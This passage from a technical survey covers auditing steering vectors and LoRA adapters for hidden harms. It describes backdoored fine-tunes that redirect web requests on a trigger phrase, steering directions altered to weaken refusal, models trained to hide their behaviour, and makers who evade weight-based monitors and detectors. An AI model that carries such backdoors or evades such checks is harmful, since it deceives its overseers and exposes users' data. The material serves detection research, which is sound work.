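The refusal check failed on all three models. A working check needs a clearly positive correlation between a direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, but the correlations were −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02. With only about 50 directions per model, the researchers couldn't rule out a weak relationship. Even after they adjusted for each direction's strength, though, the upper ends of the 95% intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19.

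The two experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested mostly social and safety-related traits under a jailbreak. Without the jailbreak, the same directions usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. Ong and colleagues tested mostly directions for style and helpfulness, without jailbreaks, and kept the strengths low enough for the text to stay coherent. The check may therefore work for directions that strongly oppose refusal when the model is under a jailbreak, and fail for the ordinary directions that make up most of a collection.

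A cosine is also symmetric, so it forecasts the same effect for each behaviour in a pair on the other. One of the two forecasts must be wrong for the 18 to 26% of pairs whose effects on each other have opposite signs, such as thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure. Ong and colleagues tested these pairs individually and confirmed 39 of 39 on the smaller Gemma, 89 of 90 on the larger one and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

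Asymmetry can't explain the whole failure. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric forecast could still get one effect right in each of those pairs and both in the others, for an accuracy of 87%. Raw cosine predicted the sign correctly in only 66 to 75% of its strongest forecasts.

Directions at right angles can also have similar effects once later layers have processed them, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out shared side effects. Yap found a cosine of −0.017 between a direction for eagerness to use tools and one for risk-taking, which is what chance would give in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Yet both made the model ask the user for help less often, by 0.60 and 0.51 standard deviations. Yap concluded that all five of the traits tested mainly moved the model along a single scale, from deferring to the user to acting alone.

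### Forecasting with a map and probes

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that estimates what the layers after the steering point do to a direction. It requires no steering, only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the base model, compared with about 128,000 for the full sweep. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at the layer where the direction will be added and at another layer four or five layers later. Have a judge model score every answer on every behaviour.
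2. For each behaviour j, train a *probe* r_j, a linear formula that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The researchers used ridge regression, which keeps the entries of W small so that it does not fit noise.
4. Send the direction v through the map, and compare the result with each probe:

forecast for behaviour j = (W v) · r_j

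If the number is positive, steering should strengthen the affected behaviour, and if it is negative, steering should weaken it. The forecast uses a direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, so the predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from the predicted effect of steering B on A.

For example, let thoroughness have the direction (1, 0) and uncertainty disclosure the direction (0, 1), and let their probes be the same two vectors. Their cosine is 0. Suppose the fitted matrix W has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.8, 1). Then

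W(1, 0) = (1, 0.8), so thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.8

W(0, 1) = (−0.5, 1), so uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5

The signs match the ones that Ong and colleagues measured on the smaller Gemma, although the numbers here are invented.

To test the method, the researchers predicted the side effects of directions that they had left out when tuning it. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the sign was right 68% of the time on the smaller Gemma, 78% on the larger one and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have scored 50 to 58%. The advantage over raw cosine was only 2 to 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast did better at ranking a direction's side effects from most positive to most negative:

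| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Map and probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the nearest measured direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The numbers are rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the measurements are noisy, the highest correlation any method could reach is between 0.83 and 0.91. The numbers cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours for which the probes were reliable. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations for the map and probes fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

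In the last row, the auditor uses cosine similarity to find the most similar direction whose side effects have already been measured, rather than to compare the unfamiliar direction with a refusal direction. All of the measured side effects then become the forecast. For new directions, this did better than the map and probes on all three models. Ong and colleagues released their matrices, so an auditor who works with one of these models can get a first guess without rerunning the sweep. A library is evidently more useful when it records measured effects as well as names.

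The forecast from the map and probes also doesn't predict the size of an effect, only its sign and rank, so an auditor can't tell from it whether refusal will fall by 2 or 20 percentage points. It misses most large effects too. The strongest tenth of its forecasts included only 18 to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it got the sign of those right at least 90% of the time. Some behaviours move easily whatever the direction. On average, the five behaviours that other directions moved most included two or three of a new direction's largest side effects, while the forecast's top five included one or two. It may be best to start testing with the behaviours that usually move and then add those at the top of the forecast.

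Most of the error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the rank correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better overall than the forecasts. A probe trained on ordinary text can detect a behaviour there but still give wrong results for activations that steering has pushed into an unusual range.

Calculating the length of Wv takes little compute and helps identify directions with large side effects overall. Rankings by this length correlated with rankings by total side effects at 0.51 to 0.79. Some of this correlation came from differences in strength, because the researchers used lower strengths for more disruptive directions. With strength held constant, the correlations were about 0.6 on the larger Gemma and on Qwen, and the result for the smaller Gemma was inconclusive. All of these tests used directions from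 honest makers, and the researchers designed the method for side effects introduced by accident.

### Removing a known direction

If an unfamiliar direction v points against refusal, the auditor can remove its refusal component before using it. The formula is the same one that removes a single SAE feature, v′ = v − (v · r) r, except that r is now the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The cosine of v′ with refusal is then zero. For example, if r = (1, 0) and v = (−0.3, 0.95), then v · r = −0.3 and v′ = (0, 0.95), which keeps 91% of v's squared length.

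*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) found that directions with a hidden component that weakens refusal can pass ordinary checks of their labelled behaviour. The paper tested eight combinations of a model (Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B) and a harmless label, such as answering in Spanish or in lower case. The altered directions made the models answer 20 to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the unaltered versions.

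Removing the refusal direction undid about 82% of this increase on average, and it changed the labelled behaviour by no more than 9 percentage points. It also had little effect on honest directions, so an auditor can apply it without knowing whether a file is hostile. The researchers estimated the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

The cosine with the refusal direction also separated the two groups. Honest directions had cosines between −0.10 and 0.10, while the altered ones pointed against refusal, with average cosines from −0.22 to −0.59. At a cosine of −0.22, the component along the refusal direction makes up only about 5% of the squared length.

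The researchers also tested a maker who knew that the auditor would reject any direction pointing against refusal with a cosine above a set limit. With a limit of 0.10, this maker achieved only 3% of the increase in harmful answers that was possible without the check. The figure was at most 9% for all five limits tested, from 0.05 to 0.30. But the researchers tested only one combination, the lower-case direction for Llama, and only one kind of harm, weaker refusal. A limit of 0.10 would also reject the persona direction with cosines of −0.18 and −0.28, whatever its maker intended. Rejecting such a direction outright may be too strict, but its effect on refusal deserves a test.

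For directions that nobody altered, the same repair works much less well. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, removing the refusal direction reduced the steering's effect on unsafe answers by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, repeated the test with directions for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They compared it with removing a direction that they learned separately for this purpose. The percentages are the average share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer across seven attack scenarios:

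| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original direction | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 13% of the harm on the smaller Qwen, 45% on the larger one and 15% on Llama. To find a better direction to remove from the steering vector v, Li and Kasneci adjusted a unit vector r so that steering with v − (v · r) r restored refusal of harmful requests. They also required the intended effect to stay close to the original and refusals of harmless requests not to increase. On average, the repaired directions kept 88 to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose by about 4 percentage points in the worst case. The repair also worked on three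 kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had not used to find r.

The results are compatible because a model can have several directions that affect refusal. Suppose a steering direction lowers a refusal score by 3c + 2b, where c is its component against the known refusal direction and b is its component along another direction the auditor doesn't know about. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the score falls by 1.6, and removing the known component undoes 1.5 of that, or 94%. With c = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the score falls by 1.15, and the same removal undoes only 0.15, or 13%. The altered directions in the experiment by Aidakhmetov and colleagues resemble the first case, because their harm lay mainly along the direction the auditor checked. The honest directions that Li and Kasneci tested are closer to the second. Later layers can also turn what remains of a direction back into a push against refusal,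 which a comparison at one layer cannot detect.

A large cosine with a known harmful direction is therefore a good reason to test for that harm and try the projection, but a small one is only weak evidence that the direction is safe. After removing anything, the auditor should repeat the behavioural sweep with v′, including harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, because the formula guarantees a cosine of zero whether or not the repair worked.

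## Reading an adapter's weight change

An auditor who looks only at an adapter's average shift can miss a backdoor that their prompts rarely or never trigger. The weight change ΔW does not depend on the prompts, so the auditor can analyse the matrix itself to see which inputs it responds to and what it adds to the model's activations.

### What a weight change reads and writes

An adapter of rank 1 changes a weight matrix by ΔW = b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, it adds

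ΔW x = (a · x) b

The vector a shows which inputs the adapter responds to, and b shows what it adds to the output. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 3), the adapter adds (0, 6) for the input (2, 5) and nothing for the input (0, 5).

Training can produce this form by itself. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that when gradient descent adjusts a matrix to fit a single input, every step adds the outer product of some output vector and that input. The total change then has rank 1, and the vector *a* points along the input. A trigger that recurs in many training examples comes close to this case, so there is reason to expect it to leave a direction that can be found in the weight change.

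For higher ranks, singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change into rank-one parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is an input direction and each u an output direction, all of length 1. The singular values σ give the sizes of the parts, from largest to smallest. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's, so the size of the response to x is

‖ΔW x‖² = Σ σₖ² (vₖ · x)²

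An input at right angles to every v gets no response at all.

The auditor doesn't need to multiply B and A into a full matrix first. Han and colleagues get the exact decomposition from the two thin matrices:

1. Apply QR decomposition to B and to Aᵀ, which gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles, and each R is only r by r.
2. Multiply the small matrices: M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
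3. Decompose M by SVD: M = Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. Compute U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Their columns are the u's and v's of ΔW, and the entries of Σ are its singular values.

This works because ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, and multiplying by either Q preserves lengths and angles. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this method takes roughly 525,000 operations instead of 134 million. The auditor then multiplies the singular values by the scaling factor in the configuration file, usually lora_alpha / r.

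The SVD also removes the ambiguity in B and A, with two exceptions, because every pair with the same product gives the same parts. A u and its v can both change sign, so a list of words for u might describe what the adapter adds or what it removes. If two singular values are equal, the directions for those two parts are also arbitrary.

The meaning of the directions depends on which matrix the adapter changes. The attention output projection and the MLP's down-projection write to the residual stream, so their u's resemble steering directions, and an auditor can read them with a lens or an SAE. The query, key and value matrices read from the residual stream, so their v's lie in it. Their u's lie in the internal space of an attention head, where a vocabulary lens doesn't apply.

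SVD can also mix separate behaviours. *weights could be helpful for interpretation*, a blog post about *Watch the Weights*, acknowledges that the method assumes singular vectors are the right units. Suppose an adapter writes b₁ = (1, 0) on legal questions, which makes answers more formal, and b₂ = (0.8, 0.6) on medical questions, which makes them longer. If the two input directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the output singular directions point along b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂, with singular values of √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The larger part looks like a single behaviour, "longer and more formal", and the smaller one looks like a trade-off between length and formality, but the adapter learned a separate behaviour for each type of question.

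### Keeping only the largest part

In some adapters, one part of the weight change is much larger than the rest. The *stable rank*, the sum of all σₖ² divided by σ₁², measures this. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, it is 110 / 100 = 1.1. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* decomposed adapters from AuditBench, whose models each have one hidden behaviour and were also trained not to confess it. In an example adapter, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

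The researchers guessed that the largest part held the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts held the effects of the training against confession. They cut every matrix down to its largest part, gave the resulting model 15 prompts that invited a confession, and had GPT-5 make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the answers. One of the guesses was right for 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations. Part of the gap may come from a difference in how well the models could report their own behaviour, since before the training against confession the document-trained models had confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%.

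The guess about what each part holds is still unverified. In a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, the largest part alone revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. An auditor can try several ranks with little effort. But every model in these experiments had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often a model with a clean adapter would report a made-up behaviour under the same test.

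### Singular directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan use singular directions to monitor a model while it runs. They decompose the weight change in each layer's attention output projection and MLP down-projection and keep the top 20 output directions from each, for 40 per layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they compute the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later prompt produces a value outside any direction's range, the monitor flags the prompt and widens that range.

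A simple count gives an upper limit on the false positive rate. Among n ordinary prompts, each is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the newest one sets a record high with probability 1/n. It sets a record low with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%, probably in part because an unusual prompt tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

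The researchers tested five published LoRA backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For four of them, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer. For the fifth, it flagged 27% before the answer began and 67% by the end. That backdoor's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", and ordinary conversations containing these words had already widened the ranges. When the backdoor was retrained with rarer triggers, the monitor flagged 53% and 70% at the same points, so common words may not fully explain the misses. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged 99 to 100% of triggered requests. BEAT, a detector that doesn't use the weights, flagged at most 32% on any of these models, with false positives held to 2%.

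The monitor can catch a trigger only when someone uses it. To find out in advance what the directions mean, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead decode the directions into tokens with a lens.

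A missing topic is weaker evidence than one that appears. Zhong and Raghunathan found political content in 2 to 4% of the training examples they sampled for the OLMo model, but none of its summaries mentioned politics. The training may not have changed the model's political behaviour, or the directions may have missed the change. A backdoor would also go unnoticed if its trigger never appeared in the million conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan also say their monitor is not robust against a maker who knows about it.

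### A page of affected tokens

A backdoor's effect may be visible in the weights even if the auditor never finds its trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this with copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When a prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the backdoored copies changed the destination of the request, for example from billing.northwind.test to billing.northwind.invalid. In a real product, such a change could send private data to an attacker.

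A fixed script compares a fine-tune with its base model and writes one page with two tables of 40 rows. The *directions table* covers every layer. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the combined value and output matrix of each attention head, the script takes the 16 largest output directions. It adds the 32 MLP neurons whose output weights changed most, giving 2,304 directions in total. It scores each direction against all 262,144 tokens with the logit lens and converts the scores into standard deviations from the mean. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the table ignores the sign of the score. The table can therefore show that the change affects "invalid", but not whether the word becomes more or less likely.

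These directions miss much of the change. In three fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the 16 largest directions held only 15 to 19% of the squared size of the MLP change in a typical layer. The *answer-token table* therefore uses the entire change in one place, the last layer's MLP. Its output needs no further layers before scoring, so the script can compute what it does to each token:

1. Collect the 115 distinct tokens in the correct answers to six ordinary example tasks.
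2. Feed each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, into the last MLP of the base model and of the fine-tune.
3. Subtract the base model's output from the fine-tune's, and score the difference against the vocabulary.
4. List the five tokens that rise most.

In one backdoored model, the row for "test" lists "invalid" and four variants of it. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the row shows that the fine-tune pushes the model towards "invalid" around the point where it is about to write "test". The script doesn't run any text through either model, and the page doesn't show which trigger turns the behaviour on.

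Ordinary fine-tuning also moves many tokens, so Bulut trained clean *reference updates* from the same base model, 30 for the directions table and 22 for the answer-token table. In the answer-token table, they give each row's top token a measure of how unusual its score is:

out = (z − z̄_ref) / s_ref

Here z is the token's score, and z̄_ref and s_ref are the mean and standard deviation of its scores at the same place in the reference updates. The script treats any s_ref below 0.5 as 0.5. If z is 9 and the references average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, out is 10. The page also shows how many references have the same token in their top five.

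A large out value does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The "test" row had an out value of 9.9, and none of the 22 references raised "invalid" there, but the top rows of clean references had values from 5.8 to 14.2 when each was compared with the others. The row is suspicious because the host names in the example tasks end in "test", which "invalid" would replace.

### A language model as the reviewer

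To judge that meaning, Bulut gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the page, the six example tasks and a *brief*, a few sentences describing what the fine-tune should change. Under the standard brief, the fine-tune should improve web-request code without changing where requests go. Astra reported up to three findings and the probability, from 0 to 100, of a security-relevant change that the brief didn't cover. A probability above 50 counted as a flag.

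| What the reviewer read | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored fine-tunes | 40 of 47 |
| Clean fine-tunes | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, without the rows that show the redirect | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, without the same number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that allows the redirect | 1 of 47 |

The true positive rate was 85% and the false positive rate 2.2%. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes were bad, a reviewer with these rates would flag eight or nine of them and about 22 clean ones. The reviewer also described the redirect accurately in all 40 correct flags. The results with rows removed show that its verdict depended on the evidence rather than on a general difference between the pages.

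The brief matters because a company might deliberately move its code to a new domain, and the weight change would then look the same as one from an attack. A method that only detects unusual changes cannot distinguish the two. For a downloaded adapter, the model card could serve as the brief, but Bulut assumes that the auditor can trust the brief.

Most of the missed backdoors came from fine-tunes with little poisoned data. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut didn't test lower rates. Six of the seven missed pages did list "invalid", but usually in only one or two rows, and the reviewer didn't act on them.

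The method's success also depends heavily on the kind of backdoor. Bulut designed the page around the redirect to .invalid, and it worked nearly as well for a redirect to .localhost, which the reviewer flagged in 14 of 16 cases. The reviewer flagged only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of a host name. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, including an error check that never fails, and the reviewer caught 2 of 16.

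### A short script and a comparison of outputs

Once the script has written the page, much of the work is done. Bulut wrote a simple rule that flags a page if a token from a host name or path strongly raises a word that the example answers don't contain. The rule also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of reviews, including ones with different briefs, the rule's balanced accuracy was 88.8% and the language model's 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on cases that should and should not raise a flag.)

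The language model needed less tuning than the rule. With its instructions unchanged, it flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones in a small set of models made from Gemma 3 1B. The rule's existing threshold did not work on these models, and the rule flagged 17 of the 27 clean ones. Results also depended on which language model did the reviewing: Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged none of the backdoors.

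Running the models worked at least as well as reading the weights. In Bulut's *output comparison*, the base model and the fine-tune each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes in total. At every position in an answer, software finds tokens that are at least twice as probable under the fine-tune as under the base model, and it keeps the changes that recur in at least three tasks. GPT-6 Astra then reviews this list instead of the weight page. It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. The improvement over the 40 flagged from the weight page could be chance (p = 0.07), but the results show no advantage from reading the weights.

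None of the six tasks contains the trigger. The comparison works because the backdoor changes the model's output probabilities even without it. The backdoored model still nearly always writes the correct host, but "invalid" has become a more likely alternative. A backdoor without this effect might escape the comparison, and Bulut notes that the hidden rules were not designed with this check in mind. The study also did not test either page against a maker who adapts to it. Such a maker would control the weights from which the script computes the page, and might be able to influence the language model that reads it.

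### Why the page missed every adapter

Those results all come from full fine-tunes. Bulut also made 96 LoRA adapters, half of them with the redirect backdoor, and the gap between the two pages was then very large:

| | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

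The adapters had learned the backdoor, but they changed parts of the model that the page hardly covers. Some had rank 8 and adapted the query, key, value and output projections of attention. The others had rank 16 and adapted only the query and value projections. None changed an MLP, so the answer-token table, which reads only the last MLP, was empty.

The directions table still had entries, but it listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters. All 7 had rank 8, and the reviewer flagged none of them. The limit of 16 directions can't explain this, because at these ranks the matrices in the table can change along at most 16 directions, so the script kept them all. One possible reason is that the logit lens skips the later layers, which may turn the adapter's push into "invalid". Changes to the query and key projections also affect which earlier tokens the model attends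 to, which a list of output directions can't show.

Bulut concludes only that this page failed on two adapter configurations. The monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan did respond to triggers in LoRA backdoors, so some adapters' weights do contain usable evidence. Before relying on a weight analysis, an auditor should check that it reads the matrices listed as adapted in the configuration file. An empty table means that the method had nothing to examine, so it isn't evidence that the adapter is clean.

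### Finding the inputs that an adapter responds to

The input side of a weight change can give clues to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines the early-layer matrices that read from the residual stream. The auditor places every token in the vocabulary after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the text through the trusted base model, and records the vector x that reaches each matrix at that token. The length of ΔW x measures how strongly the fine-tune changed the model's response to the token.

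This raw length is nearly useless because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average length across clean fine-tunes, then divides by the standard deviation of its length across them. For example, a token with a length of 8, an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a corrected score of 0.5, while one with a length of 3, an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 gets a corrected score of 8.

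In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the method's highest-ranked word was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that word was "ledger". The auditor needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, but no poisoned examples. The word is only a clue, which the auditor can test by adding it to prompts. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the method reads were restored to their original values, so the behaviour is not stored mainly in those weights.

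Khilar's method reads the query, key and value matrices, which adapters commonly change, but the experiments used only full fine-tunes. Someone who knows the method's formula can also hide backdoors from it. In a small test with two backdoors, doing so reduced the number of triggers found from two to zero, and both backdoors still worked every time.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to actual adapters for image models. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, they try to find out what an adapter was trained to draw when its description is missing or false. Such adapters often depict real people. They cite a survey of the sharing site CivitAI that flagged 15% of 221,304 files as targeting real individuals.

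Their method searches for a prompt that brings out the hidden concept. In an image model, some of the adapted matrices receive only the processed text of the prompt, so software can compute their inputs without drawing anything. It takes the two largest input directions, v₁ and v₂, of each of these matrices and scores a token's vector x, scaled to length 1, by

g = (v₁ · x)² (v₂ · x)²

The product is high only if the token matches both directions. An evolutionary search combines high-scoring words and phrases into prompts and repeatedly improves them. After the search, the model generates images for a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. The software discards prompts whose images vary more with the adapter than without it. It ranks the remaining prompts higher if their images resemble those from other shortlisted prompts and differ from the base model's.

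Qiu and colleagues measured success by the distance between the resulting images and reference images of the true concept, where 0 means a perfect match. The average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best other method that also started without knowing the concept. A method that was given example images of the concept reached 0.183. For an adapter trained on the game character Chun-Li, the winning prompt contained "chunli" several times.

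The largest input directions were essential. Replacing them with random directions raised the distance to 0.334, and replacing them with the smallest ones raised it to 0.398. Skipping the image comparison raised it only to 0.130, so most of the information came from the weights. Meaningless trigger strings made the search harder. On matched adapters for two families of image models, the distance was 0.129 with readable names and 0.252 with meaningless strings, although the images still usually resembled the concept.

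The researchers also tested adapter makers who knew that the search relied on the largest input directions and tried to weaken that signal. Of the adapters that could still draw their concept, only 4% went undetected. The test covered one fixed strategy, and the method looks for a single dominant concept, so it could miss some of the concepts in an adapter that has several. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a revealing prompt is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

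## Screening adapters with classifiers trained on many others

Someone who runs a repository with thousands of adapters can't sweep and decode every one by hand, but a classifier can screen them first with less work. Researchers train many adapters for a base model, some clean and some with backdoors, and fit a classifier that uses the adapters' weights to distinguish the two groups. It can then score a new adapter without running the base model or knowing the trigger. The score's reliability depends on how closely the new adapter resembles the ones used to train the classifier.

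### Five statistics of a weight change

A backdoor is usually a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reason that such a rule should concentrate the weight change in a few large parts. They measure this with five statistics of ΔW, where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values from largest to smallest:

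- The leading singular value, σ₁, is the size of the largest part.
- The Frobenius norm, √(Σ σₖ²), is the size of the whole change.
- The energy concentration, σ₁ / Σ σₖ, is the largest part's share of the total.
- The spectral entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ, is high when the parts have similar sizes and low when one dominates.
- The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few entries are extreme.

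Two invented weight changes with the same total of singular values show what the middle three measure:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Energy concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

The detector would treat the second change as more suspicious on all three counts.

Each statistic x then becomes a distance from the norm, z = (x − μ) / s, where μ and s are a mean and standard deviation from reference adapters. In one example, a poisoned adapter had a leading singular value of 8.5, while clean ones averaged 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so z was 2.4. Logistic regression combines the distances into a probability:

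P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the detector flags an adapter if its score exceeds a threshold.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. It summed the changes to the query, key, value and output matrices of layer 21 and computed the five statistics on the result. On a held-out test, the classifier correctly labeled 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, which gives the 97% accuracy reported in the abstract. One false alarm in 50 is still compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 9%.

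In the latest version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed the five statistics separately for each of the four matrices, which gave 20 features. This keeps changes to different matrices from cancelling, as they can in the sum. They also added Qwen and Gemma models, and the detector separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in all three model families.

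Each detector, however, is fit to a single family of base models. Across 2,104 adapters, the family affected the statistics more than a backdoor did, and the most informative statistic differed between families. An auditor with an adapter for a new family would therefore first need a labelled collection of that family's adapters to train a detector.

How well clean and poisoned adapters separate also depends on the layer. On a combined measure of separation from 0 to 1, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Rank had less effect, with scores at layer 21 between 0.61 and 0.79 for ranks from 8 to 32. An auditor should therefore check which layers the adapter changes, as well as which matrices.

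### Giving the classifier the whole weight change

The earlier approach classifies adapters directly from their weight changes rather than from summary statistics. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several base models, tasks and kinds of trigger. For each adapter, the method multiplies out ΔW for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A small neural network takes the stack as input and classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

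Accuracy was between 98 and 100% when the test adapters came from the same kinds of attack as the training adapters. The classifier needed few examples. On one dataset, 100 training adapters gave 97% accuracy and 200 gave 100%. But the classifier's input has a fixed size, so a base model with different dimensions requires a new one.

Different pairs of A and B can give the same ΔW, so a classifier trained on A and B could learn accidents of how the maker stored the adapter. The network avoids this problem because it takes ΔW as input. Han and colleagues avoid it with their singular value decomposition, fixing the signs by a convention so that equivalent pairs give the same input. They then turn each part of the decomposition into one input vector for a transformer, which combines the parts within each matrix, then combines the matrices, and outputs a single vector that describes the adapter.

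Other models can use this vector to predict more than whether an adapter has a backdoor. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to predict what data an adapter had learned from, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. For image adapters trained on faces, AUROC averaged 0.90 across facial attributes, compared with 0.61 for the best network that read A and B without allowing for the ambiguity. For adapters trained on bird pictures, it was 0.74. Language adapters trained on texts with particular emotions were much harder to classify, with an AUROC of 0.61.

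The method was better at predicting skill. It predicted the accuracy of adapters trained on a set of school science questions, using many different training settings, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. This shows that the weights indicate how well training on one task went, but not that anyone could predict an unfamiliar adapter's score on an arbitrary test.

The same vectors can help find similar adapters. Han and colleagues used them to search a mixed pool for adapters trained on a given task. Their rankings scored 0.66 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on raw weights. For adapters trained on mathematics problems, however, raw weights did better, scoring 0.33 against 0.25. An adapter labelled "medical questions" is worth examining more closely if its nearest neighbours all write code.

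A collection of adapters can also be useful without labels. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on a sample from about 65,000 image adapters. Each adapter makes the same image model draw one synthetic face. Once compressed, each adapter is a point in a *latent space*, and padding allows adapters of different ranks to be placed in the same space. The experiments test whether new points produce new faces, whether moving a point changes a chosen attribute, and how well the space tolerates such moves.

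An auditor might be able to use such a map to see which known adapters a new one resembles. But these adapters share a base model and a single purpose, so the main differences between them are between faces. Language adapters in a public repository vary in task, rank, training method and which matrices they adapt, and a map of them might mostly separate them by those choices.

### Attacks that were not in the training set

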